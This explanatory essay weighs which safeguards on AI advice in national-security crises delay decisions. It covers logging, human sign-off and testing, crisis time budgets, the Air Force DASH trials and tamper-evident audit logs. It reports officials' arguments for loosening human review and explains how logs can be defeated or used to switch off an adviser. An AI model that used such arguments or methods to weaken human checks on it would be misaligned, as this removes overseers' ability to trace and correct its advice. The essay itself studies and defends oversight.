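# Which safeguards on AI advice slow decisions in a national crisis, and which cost little time

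## The speed objection to safeguards on AI advice

The speed objection is that a state should drop or loosen safeguards on AI advice because they slow its decisions relative to its rivals'. Researchers and officials have proposed safeguards ranging from automatic logs to bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions. Governments increasingly use AI to help with the reading, sorting and drafting that officers and analysts do before a commander, minister or president makes a national-security decision. An AI adviser summarises, assesses or recommends but does not itself act. Many AI advisers are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that write text in reply to a request.

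### What an AI adviser does

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on US military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts about unusual military movement. For each target on its ranked list, it gives the sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the harm a strike would do nearby. An analyst picks a target and asks for courses of action, which are the worked-out options that staff present to a decision-maker. The system then pairs the available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions.

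Then new intelligence shows that the target is preparing to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in position. The revised option requires a munition with a larger blast radius, so the system also supplies a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the greater risk to civilians.

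The system in this case took over summarising, drafting, and redrafting when the facts changed. People still made the choice, and they had to make it before the target left. In a national crisis, staff further up the hierarchy could use the same functions, for example to summarise reports of a mobilisation and draft options for a cabinet.

It is tempting to treat such a system as harmless because a person has the last word. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject this, on the ground that the system has already shaped the options by the time anyone weighs them. If false sensor data misled it, or if it leans towards escalation, the commander receives a tidy list with the error inside. Staff in a hurry are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Six kinds of safeguard aim at these dangers:

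- Logging automatically records what an AI adviser received, what it produced and who used it.
- Provenance marking labels a passage as the work of AI and shows which model made it and which sources it rests on.
- Prior testing and permissions settle, before any crisis, which tasks a system does well enough and who may use it for them.
- Human sign-off requires a named person to approve an AI output before anyone uses it or acts on it.
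- An independent analysis channel provides a second assessment from people who have not seen the AI adviser's output.
- A launch-decision ban forbids AI to make a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in wider versions forbids it even to inform one.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for several of these safeguards at once, including logs, testing, a named individual accountable for each engagement, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. People raise the speed objection because review at each stage takes time, and the target may leave before it is finished.

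### The objection and its premises

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, has made the case for speed bluntly. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins." He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely an AI system pursues what its operators intend.

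The argument about rivals appears in its strongest form in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security publication. Its author starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a common military model of decision-making. The author argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but cannot shorten the time a person takes to decide. An adversary that also lets the machine decide would complete the loop orders of magnitude faster. Against such an adversary, the author concludes, full human control "guarantees we lose before we can control anything."

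For this to count against safeguards on AI advice, four things have to be true.

The speed objection assumes that rivals are willing to take people out of the decision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump wrote of competitors who employ military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he named no country or system. The Cipher Brief author writes more cautiously that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling." Neither gives evidence that a rival state has removed human checks from its crisis decisions. A government that worries about losing control of its forces also has its own reasons to keep those checks.

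The speed objection holds only if deciding sooner brings a worthwhile advantage. The article's best evidence that it does comes from computer security. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack exploiting it fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. At that pace, a defender who has a human review every proposed patch is in trouble. It is far less clear that a cabinet considering a mobilisation is in the same position, and the author does not claim that it is. The author limits the argument to "a specific class of decisions" and lists planning and intelligence analysis, which cover most of what an AI adviser does, among the fields where "humans add real value."

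The speed objection depends on the factual claim that safeguards lengthen the decision, which could be true of human sign-off without being true of logging. Neither Hegseth nor the Cipher Brief author considers the safeguards separately. The article deals almost entirely with human review, and its reasoning does not apply to automatic logging or to a second team that works at the same time as the first.

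For the objection to hold, the delay must also do more harm than the safeguard prevents. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment asserts this without estimating either harm. The Cipher Brief author makes a good argument for it. Redoing the system's work uses up most of the time the system saved, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it can't tell whether the system reasoned correctly and, under pressure, will end up approving whatever appears on the screen. That kind of approval takes time and protects almost nobody. The author cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate target lists in Gaza. Its operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and approved the lists even though they could not meaningfully verify them.

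This is a serious problem for human sign-off. The author recommends that commanders either slow or narrow the system until a person can really check it, or admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls and accountability to match.

Even if rivals are as fast as the article warns they could be, and faster decisions help, it still matters which safeguards slow decisions and by how much.

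### What the January memorandum would speed up

When officials talk about speed, they tend to conflate decision tempo with fielding speed. Decision tempo is the time from the first sign of an event to an authorised decision about it. Fielding speed is the time it takes to test, approve and deploy an AI system before anyone uses it in a crisis. Most of what Hegseth ordered in January concerns fielding, as the deadlines show.

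| Order in the memorandum | Time set | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the latest AI models | Within 30 days of public release | Fielding speed |
| Set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute | Monthly | Fielding speed |
| Justify any refusal of a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office | Within 7 days | Fielding speed |
| Have the first users of seven "pace-setting" AI projects demonstrate them | Within six months | Fielding speed |
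| Write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services | Within 180 days | Permitted uses |
| Report deployment velocity for those projects | Monthly | Fielding speed |
| Report operational cycle time for those projects | Monthly | Possibly decision tempo |

Hegseth's list of "blockers" also concerns delays before a system enters service. He named data sharing, authorisations to operate (the formal approvals that let a computer system run on the department's networks), test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring, and other policies "that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding." None of these is a step that a duty officer takes during a crisis. The memorandum does contain a promise measured in hours, but it is for a project that turns technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons, which is development work. The unclassified text does not mention logs, provenance labels,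 human approval of AI output, second assessments or nuclear weapons, though there is a classified annex that may differ.

Hegseth and his officials used the same sense of speed in public. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports the speech in which Hegseth declared "Speed wins; speed dominates" and immediately gave his staff 30 days to define metrics for AI deployment velocity. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Under Secretary Emil Michael promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry." He measures speed by software companies' release schedules, which have no obvious bearing on how quickly a rival government can decide.

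A shorter notice, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, joins the two ideas in a single sentence, saying that the department must match the private sector's speed to maintain "decision superiority on the battlefield." That may be right, since better tools can lead to better and quicker decisions, but the claim needs an argument and the notice doesn't give one.

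The memorandum covers more than procurement. Hegseth asked for "operational cycle-time metrics" as well as deployment metrics. He did not define the term, but it most naturally means the time a unit takes to get from information to action, which includes the decision. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. He also told the department to redesign its existing workflows as if today's AI had been available when they were first drawn up, and a human approval step is part of a workflow. A project leader who reports cycle time to the Deputy Secretary every month also has a reason to trim checks, even those that aren't on any list of blockers.

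Trump's June memorandum, which outranks Hegseth's, has the same emphasis. Trump told agencies to give national-security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but kept a requirement for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift from governance first to adoption first that retains human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. It also notes an assumption in the design, that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates." The distinction also matters during a crisis, because a check that runs alongside other work need not delay it, whereas a gate stops later work until someone gives approval.

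Trump also ordered an update within 90 days to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the policy covers weapons, not systems that only analyse and recommend. The objection that safeguards slow AI advice therefore does not apply to the 2023 version.

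### Why an argument about fielding does not settle tempo

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing a new AI adviser takes 90 days, human sign-off on its output takes 20 minutes, and a crisis leaves a government six hours to decide. Dropping the tests would put the system into service three months earlier but save none of the six hours, because the testing would have finished before the crisis began. Dropping the sign-off would save up to 20 minutes of the six hours but would not put the system into service any sooner. So even if Hegseth is entirely right about slow certification, it doesn't follow that anyone should drop sign-off in a crisis. Nor would proof that sign-off wastes time in a crisis be a reason to skip the tests.

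People who raise the speed objection disagree about testing. Hegseth listed it among the obstacles to remove. The Cipher Brief author, who presses the case about decision tempo much harder than he does, wants more of it. The author argues that trust in autonomous systems has to come from testing, deliberate attempts to break them and trials under realistic conditions, and that this work "cannot be skipped because the adversary is moving fast." The two texts therefore can't be combined into one general case for speed, since each reaches a conclusion that the other does not support.

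A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency goes further in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, calling the supposed conflict between AI safety and AI performance a "false dichotomy." The former officer argues that the most accurate and reliable model is also the safest, and that the department should accredit each model for a particular use before it reaches the field. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks tested systems give worse advice, but it does less to answer Hegseth, who objects to delay. Accreditation for each use takes time, and a model that passes after a year may be out of date by then.

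The time a state takes to field a system can sometimes affect how quickly it decides in a crisis. A state that fields slowly may enter a crisis with an older model than its rival has, and get poorer summaries or wait longer for them. If a crisis lasts for months, or creates a task for which nobody approved the system beforehand, approval has to happen within the time budget, the time available before the decision loses its value or events overtake it. Hurried fielding can also slow decisions, because staff who know they have no test results to rely on may well decide to check the system's work by hand during the crisis.

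## How much time a crisis allows and how to calculate a safeguard's delay

Whether a safeguard takes too long depends on how much time the crisis allows, which varies widely. A missile interceptor may have to act within seconds of a launch, while a president may have days to decide how to respond to an attack on an ally. A two-minute check would finish too late for the interceptor but would barely delay the president's decision.

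### Four time budgets

Emil Michael gave the shortest figure in the recent American debate, 90 seconds. On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the Pentagon's rules were keeping pace with its autonomous weapons. He said Directive 3000.09 needed updating and cited Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), records his hope that an autonomous interceptor in space could destroy a hypersonic missile from China "in the first 90 seconds of launch", before it released its warheads and decoys.

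Michael's 90 seconds is a goal, but the physical limit is not much longer. An interceptor of this kind has to reach the missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. An American Physical Society study group (2025) modelled North Korean missiles with burn times of 289 seconds for a liquid-fuelled missile and 170 seconds for a solid-fuelled one. According to *The "Golden Dome"*, a critical account of space-based interceptors, a missile from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds, and designers could shorten the burn further. An earlier American Physical Society study pointed out that detection, decision, launch and interception must all happen during the burn. A person who took one minute to approve the shot would use two-thirds of Michael's 90 seconds.

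This is a good argument for automating the shot, if the interceptor is ever built. Defense One (2026) reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a House subcommittee in April that the interceptor would not go into production if it proved unaffordable. But the argument does not apply to advice. The interceptor acts by itself and nobody receives a recommendation, so people have to decide beforehand what it may shoot at.

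A nuclear warning leaves more time than that, though not much, and here leaders do get advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), missiles launched from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the U.S. coast might take half that. To fire back before the warheads land, the United States would have to detect the attack, assess it, inform the president, get a decision and launch. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

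Some of the other steps have published times. Welna (2017) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that an early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, after the president chooses, checking the president's identity code takes a few seconds, and formatting and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that land-based missiles would then fire in two minutes.

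Those steps take about seven minutes in total, leaving about eight minutes of a 15-minute flight and 23 of a 30-minute one. The estimate of under ten minutes therefore fits an attack from submarines quite well. For an attack from Russia, the estimate must also allow for steps with no published time, such as detecting the launch and getting the president and advisers onto a call.

The ten-minute limit also depends on policy, because it applies only if the president wants to fire before incoming warheads destroy American missiles or cut the links to them. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress required from the Pentagon, calls this situation the most dangerous but least likely of those in which a president might consider prompt nuclear use. Missile submarines on patrol would probably survive, so the president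 could wait and still retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* also says the president could wait, but notes that any nuclear detonation on US territory would be catastrophic. The 2019 study favors keeping the option of a prompt launch because it complicates an attacker's plans. Even so, a check that takes more than ten minutes might be possible if the president chose to wait.

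For a moving target, the time to decide runs out when the target leaves. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the analyst has until the enemy vehicles drive off, and nobody can know in advance when that will be. In a graver example from Chambers and colleagues, North Korea is about to disperse its mobile nuclear launchers to places where they would be harder to hit. They write that with clear warning that an adversary was about to fire, the time available might be minutes or hours. Most advice about moving targets goes to a military commander, and it would reach a president only when the target or the proposed weapon was as serious as in the North Korean case.

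Superiors sometimes create the shortage of time. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage, as in nuclear warning, from an induced one. Its example of an induced shortage is the reporting on Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system had marked. Another source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If those accounts are right, the 20-second figure reflects the workload that commanders set far more than how long the targets would have stayed in place. A government should find out which kind of shortage it has before it drops a safeguard, because it can fix an induced one by lowering the quota.

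The longest of the four time budgets is for a crisis that lasts days. If an adversary used a nuclear weapon against a US ally in a regional war, Chambers and colleagues expect that the president would have no specific deadline but would face pressure to respond "within hours or a few days". The adversary might strike again, the military position might worsen, and political support at home and abroad might weaken. The president could work through meetings of the National Security Council instead of an emergency conference call. Staff would have time to draft options, hear objections and revise, so an AI adviser could do far more of the work than it could with ten minutes' warning.

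| Case | Time budget | What ends it | Who receives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost-phase interception | 90 seconds as a goal; about 150 to 290 seconds of engine burn | The missile's engines stop | Nobody; the system acts |
| Nuclear warning | 15 to 30 minutes of flight; under 10 for the president | Warheads arrive | President and senior advisers |
| Moving target | Minutes to hours | The target leaves | Usually a commander |
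| Regional nuclear crisis | Hours to a few days | No fixed point; risk grows with delay | President and National Security Council |

### The delay a safeguard adds

A safeguard can delay a decision by less time than the safeguard itself takes. Here is an example with invented numbers. A foreign army masses on an ally's border, and a government has to decide whether to send troops. Analysts take 20 minutes to establish what has happened. Staff then spend 15 minutes drafting options with an AI adviser, while diplomats spend 40 minutes finding out what the ally wants. Ministers need both the options and the ally's answer before they can meet, and their meeting lasts 30 minutes.

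The four steps add up to 105 minutes, but the decision takes only 90 because staff draft the options while the diplomats are still on the telephone. The analysts take 20 minutes, the diplomats 40 and the ministers 30. These three steps form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length determines how long the decision takes. The options are ready 25 minutes before anyone needs them, so drafting has 25 minutes of slack, the amount of time it can run late without delaying the decision.

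A ten-minute human review of the draft options would not delay the ministers' meeting, and a 30-minute review would delay it by only five minutes. But a ten-minute review of the analysts' first assessment would delay the meeting by the full ten minutes, because everything else has to wait for that assessment, which leaves it no slack.

In general, a safeguard that lasts *d* on a step with slack *f* adds

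max(0, *d* − *f*)

to the total, which means *d* − *f* or zero, whichever is larger. To see why, call the original total *T*. The longest chain that runs through the step takes *T* − *f*. The safeguard lengthens that chain to *T* − *f* + *d*. The decision now takes as long as the longer of *T* and the new chain, so the extra time is either zero or *d* − *f*. In the example, the chain through drafting takes 65 minutes, and a 30-minute review lengthens it to 95.

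When several safeguards fall on the same chain, calculating each one's delay separately and adding up the results can underestimate the total. For example, two 15-minute reviews of the draft would each add no delay alone, but together they take 30 minutes and add five, because they share the same 25 minutes of slack.

Slack can also disappear during a crisis. If the ally answers after five minutes instead of 40, drafting becomes part of the critical path, and a ten-minute review of the draft adds ten minutes. The decision then takes 75 minutes, still less than the 90 the government had planned for. A prudent planner would calculate the delay for the fast version of the crisis as well as the expected one.

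The same arithmetic applies to the time that AI saves. If a better system cuts drafting in this example from 15 minutes to one, the ministers still can't meet until the diplomats finish. The slack on drafting grows from 25 minutes to 39, which leaves room for a much longer review without delaying the meeting. Shortening the critical path saves time only until another chain of tasks becomes the longest. Cutting the diplomats' work from 40 minutes to ten would save 25 minutes, not 30, because the ministers would then be waiting for the draft.

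Real decisions are also less orderly than the example. Chambers and colleagues expect leaders to go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, particularly when they have time. They criticise the usual picture of nuclear decision-making as a straight line from warning to options to orders. A safeguard on a repeated step can cause delay each time. If staff redraft the options six times, a five-minute sign-off with no slack adds 30 minutes, about 1% of a 48-hour crisis. In a nuclear warning there would hardly be time for a second draft, but a single five-minute sign-off would use at least half of the president's ten minutes.

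### Safeguards that cause a delay only sometimes

Some safeguards delay a decision only under certain conditions. For example, a rule might require a hold when two intelligence sources contradict each other. The average delay is the probability of a hold, *p*, times the delay a hold causes. If a step with no slack has a 5% chance of a ten-minute hold, the average delay is 30 seconds.

A safeguard's worst-case delay has to fit the time budget, as well as its average delay. The hold averages thirty seconds because it would take no time in 19 crises out of 20 and ten minutes in the twentieth. With a six-minute budget, the ten-minute hold alone would overrun the deadline by four minutes. The average is useful for planning the workload of an office that handles thousands of routine requests, but it doesn't help a president who faces one nuclear warning and gets the ten-minute hold.

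The 5% may be too low. Contradictory reports are more common in a confused crisis than in an exercise, so a rule triggered by contradictions will cause more holds when time is short. Using several rules also makes a hold more likely. If five independent rules each have a 5% chance of causing a hold, the chance of at least one hold is about 23%.

A government can deal with this by limiting the hold. If reviewers have three minutes before the output goes forward with a warning that the review is unfinished, the longest delay is three minutes and the average is nine seconds. This keeps the delay within the time available but gives up some protection. The three minutes would also have to include any wait for an available reviewer, which can take longer than the review.

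### What the Air Force timed

Published data on how much time AI saves come mainly from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials in Las Vegas in 2025. The second trial, DASH-2, covered the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six company teams and one military team first watched battle-management crews do this without help, then spent two weeks building and adjusting software. The final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the software.

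Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. But he said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being matched to a target in cloudy weather. He thought people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

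The U.S. Department of War was more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This doesn't contradict Claude, since crews under pressure also propose plans that wouldn't work. The counts are harder to reconcile. The department reported 30 times more options, but ten against three is only about three times as many. It may have been counting total output, because two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could review all of those, since 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours.

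DASH-3, held in September, set a harder task. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for a bomber that might include its route, refuelling, surveillance and the suppression of air defences. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best reached 97%.

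The gap between 48% and 97% is less decisive than it looks because the first figure is for typical human performance and the second is for the best machine. Henley gives no figure for the other systems. The people were also at a disadvantage, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and gave them an hour for problems that spanned several military domains. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data crews normally use. A trained crew on a familiar problem would probably have done better than 48%, and perhaps faster than 19 minutes.

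Both people and machines received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand. The company behind the best system (97%) had also reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form that its software could use. This work adds no delay if staff can do it before a crisis. But if the facts change and someone has to prepare the data again, the calculation should include that preparation time, which Henley's "under one minute" leaves out.

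All of these figures come from the organisation that ran the trials and wants the software to succeed. Henley doesn't explain how the judges decided that an option was viable or how many options they examined. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes with apparent confidence. He also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

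For the speed objection, though, the main limit is that the Air Force timed the drafting of options, not decisions. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the programme's own model of planning. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the AI's drafts were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so someone still had to finish them. The problems were also tactical. Whether a bomber has enough fuel is a question with a definite answer, unlike whether an ally will stand firm after a blockade begins.

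### Spending some of the saved time on a check

If the DASH-3 figures are right and carry over to a real headquarters, AI cuts drafting from 19 minutes to one. A five-minute review by an officer would bring the total to six minutes, which is still 13 minutes faster than without AI. The review would have to take more than 18 minutes before staff with AI became slower than staff without it.

The saving may be larger than this. About half of the human options in DASH-3 weren't viable, so a careful commander would want somebody to check those too. If the old process already included a five-minute review, AI adds no review time and the headquarters saves all 18 minutes.

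The calculation holds only if an officer can review the whole set of options in five minutes. If each of ten options took five minutes, the review would take 50 minutes, and the new process would take 32 minutes longer than the old drafting alone. To shorten the review, several officers could work at the same time, or one officer could review only the commander's preferred option. Skipping the review would be unwise even with the best system, because if each option has an independent 97% chance of being viable, about 26% of ten-option sets would contain at least one that isn't.

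Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save time in nuclear early warning, where supporters hope that faster processing of sensor data will give leaders longer to decide. They argue that even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and that the stakes are so high that people must check each warning. Many AI systems are opaque, which slows the check because people have to work out why the system raised the alarm. They think the checking could take as much time as the system saved, or more.

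They offer no timings, but the figures for nuclear warning support them. If the assessment takes three minutes today, AI can save at most three minutes on it, and any check that takes longer leaves the president with less time than before. The argument is much weaker for a headquarters that has 18 minutes to draft options. This is a reason to judge AI in early warning separately from AI that drafts plans, even when a government buys both from the same company.

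### When a rival saves the same time

The headquarters is 13 minutes faster than it used to be. A supporter of the speed objection can fairly reply that the relevant comparison is with an opponent. If a rival adopts the same tools but skips the review, it saves the full 18 minutes, five more than the headquarters.

If nature or engineering fixes the deadline, a rival's use of AI doesn't shorten it. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive whether or not Russia used AI to plan the attack, so the defending government keeps whatever time its own use of AI saved.

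If the deadline is the rival's next move, it now comes 18 minutes sooner, but the government's decision comes only 13 minutes sooner. The government therefore has five minutes less to spare than before either side used AI. For example, if the rival would have moved after 60 minutes without AI and the government needed 50 to decide, the government had ten minutes to spare. With AI, the rival moves after 42 minutes and the government decides after 37, which leaves five. A government that used to need 57 minutes would now need 44 and would decide two minutes too late. Without the review, it would have decided three minutes before the rival moved.

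The rival's progress therefore means the 13 minutes are no longer reassuring. The review now uses up its full five minutes, but no more, so it makes the government late only if the government would have had fewer than five minutes to spare without it.

A safeguard's delay matters more when both sides want the same thing and only the first to act can have it, as can happen in fights over moving targets. Of two headquarters that used to tie at 19 minutes, one now finishes in one minute, and the other, which reviews its draft, takes six and loses. But the five-minute difference matters only if drafting is on the critical path for both sides and their other steps take about equally long. If a headquarters has to wait half an hour for a pilot, a lawyer or a satellite pass, the review will not determine whether it wins or loses.

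Crises that last for days are seldom races of that kind, but speed can still matter in them. Chambers and colleagues warn that an adversary might use a nuclear weapon because it expects the United States and its allies to respond too slowly. In their scenario, Russia does so in the Baltic states, hoping that NATO governments will become divided while Russian forces reinforce the territory they have taken. A reputation for slow decisions could then make an attack more likely. However, Russia would be counting on delay caused by division among allied governments. A few minutes spent checking an AI adviser's draft would not encourage such a plan, although a chain of reviews that added a day might.

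How fast rivals decide is much harder to establish. At the May hearing, Michael spoke of a 6- to 12-month American lead over China in AI, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. That lead concerns how soon each country gets better models, which affects how soon it can field them, but it can't be converted into the minutes each country takes to make a decision. Ernst said that China and Russia have fewer governance issues with AI and autonomous systems than the United States does, but she gave no example of a check that either country had dropped. A Chinese headquarters with an older model could decide faster than an American one by skipping the review, or more slowly if several layers of superiors insisted on reading the draft.

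## Logging and provenance marking

Logging and provenance marking are mostly automatic, so neither safeguard adds much time to a decision. Writing a log entry typically takes less than a millisecond. Longer delays can occur if a rule stops the AI adviser when its log fails, or if people read a provenance label and decide to check the source.

### What a log captures

Suppose a staff officer asks an AI adviser whether the army massing on an ally's border is about to attack. The system searches intelligence reports, passes six of them to a language model and returns two paragraphs. The officer changes a sentence and approves the text for the ministers' meeting.

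*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a program that could record all this as a series of linked events. The six reports are sources, and choosing them is a retrieval. The model's answer is an inference, the conclusion that goes to ministers is a decision, and the officer's approval is an attestation. The program also records any transformation of data, such as adding up the vehicles counted in several satellite images. Each event lists the person, model or component responsible and links to the events it relied on. A reviewer can follow the links from the approved text back to the six reports.

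The exact wording of a request matters too, because a small change in it can change a model's answer. For *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers made a log entry before and after each call to a language model. They kept the full request, the raw response, the times, the number of retries and the details the provider returned. Because they wrote the first entry before the call, a crash would still leave a record of the request.

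A log entry that names the model version is reliable only if the operator reports the version truthfully. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a stronger method for models that an outside company runs. The company publishes a hash of the model, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. As the model answers, the company's server saves the scores from which the model picked each token, a word or piece of a word. An auditor can later demand proof that the model with that hash produced the answer. The scores take up about a kilobyte per token, or about a megabyte for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

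### How a log exposes tampering

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Nakrani edited, deleted, inserted and reordered entries in test logs, making 2,000 alterations in all. The program detected every one, as the mathematics implies it should. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry, as long as the signer has kept the key secret. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) combines signatures with hash chains to protect AI systems that use other software.

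Someone who controls the storage can defeat a simple hash chain by altering an entry and recomputing every hash after it. To prevent this, the operator can regularly send the latest hash to an independent body, which keeps a copy out of the operator's reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that trusting a log's operator fails when the operator is itself a party to the dispute, as a ministry would be if it had run an AI adviser during a disastrous crisis. A court or a parliamentary auditor could hold the hashes, and nobody would have to wait for either body before making a decision.

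If the system records a wrong report, a hash chain preserves the mistake. Even a perfect record does not make the advice reliable. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, the records of two experiments had no technical defect, but the language models' measurements still failed a reliability test that the researchers had set in advance.

### The time it takes

*CascadeLedger* (2026) audits systems that link several language models. It records while the user waits, but can replay a request later.

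| Operation | Measured time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Record a request (*CascadeLedger*) | 0.24 milliseconds (median) | While the user waits |
| Add one event to a hash chain (Nakrani) | 0.02 milliseconds | As the system works |
| Sign a record (*Authenticated Workflows*) | 0.10 milliseconds | As the system works |
| Replay a request for an audit (*CascadeLedger*) | 0.96 milliseconds (median) | Later |
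| Verify a chain of 100,000 events (Nakrani) | 1.2 seconds | Later |

Recording adds 0.24 milliseconds to each request, so 1,000 requests made one after another would take about a quarter of a second longer, or 0.04% of a president's ten minutes. These figures come from developers' tests of their own software, and a secure government network may be much slower. But even if recording took a hundred times as long, it would add only 24 milliseconds to each request. *Authenticated Workflows* reports that asking another language model to judge whether a request is safe takes 150 to 500 milliseconds, which is far longer than recording it but still less than a second.

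Many systems save time by holding log entries in memory and writing them to disk in the background. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that an attacker who takes control of the computer can alter entries while they wait to be written. Making the computer wait until each entry is safely stored prevents this but slows everything down.

Zhao and colleagues tested this trade-off by running computers under very heavy load. One earlier tamper-evident logger used 16% to 895% extra processor time and lost more than 90% of its records in six of the seven tests. Their own system, Nitro, lost at most about 2%. It signs each entry immediately and moves it to storage later, changing the key each time so that an attacker who breaks in afterwards can't forge earlier entries.

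The loggers in these tests recorded system calls, which happen whenever a program opens a file or sends data. A busy computer makes vastly more system calls than an AI adviser receives questions, so the high overheads don't show that recording the adviser's questions and answers would slow it noticeably. They are still a reason to test security logging on the adviser's servers under crisis loads.

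### When the log fails

Logging could delay a government's decision by minutes if the AI adviser is designed to stop working when its log fails. This may happen because a disk fills up or the connection to the log server breaks. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces the control for such failures from the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this control, an organisation must alert designated people and decide what else to do, if anything. The organisation may overwrite the oldest records, stop recording or shut the system down.

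NIST also offers a stricter version, which shuts down or restricts the system if logging fails, unless another means of logging is available. None of NIST's baselines, its standard sets of controls for different risk levels, includes it. In its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, NIST accepts that an organisation may decide a logging failure isn't serious enough to justify shutting down a system its mission depends on.

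A rule that stops the adviser when its log fails would usually cause no delay. But if the log failed during a nuclear warning, a ten-minute repair could leave staff without the adviser for all the time the president had to decide. The log is also more likely to fail in a crisis, because more people use the system and an adversary may be attacking the network. An adversary who knows about the rule could switch off the adviser by filling the log's storage.

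If the adviser is unavailable, staff can still draft options by hand, though more slowly, so the decision need not stop. For a short crisis, a second log that takes over automatically is a better design than stopping the adviser when the first log fails. If the second log also fails, the adviser can carry on with a warning that nobody is recording its work, though an inquiry would then lose some of the evidence it needs. In a crisis that lasts for days, a ten-minute stop is acceptable and may be wise, since a broken log can be a sign that somebody has broken into the system.

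### Candour and secrecy

A more serious objection to logging than the milliseconds it adds is that it could discourage frankness. An official who wants to explore the case for backing down might not ask an AI adviser about it if the question could later appear in an inquiry or a newspaper. For the same reason, human advisers might keep their doubts about the AI's answers out of the system. The government would then decide just as quickly but consider fewer options.

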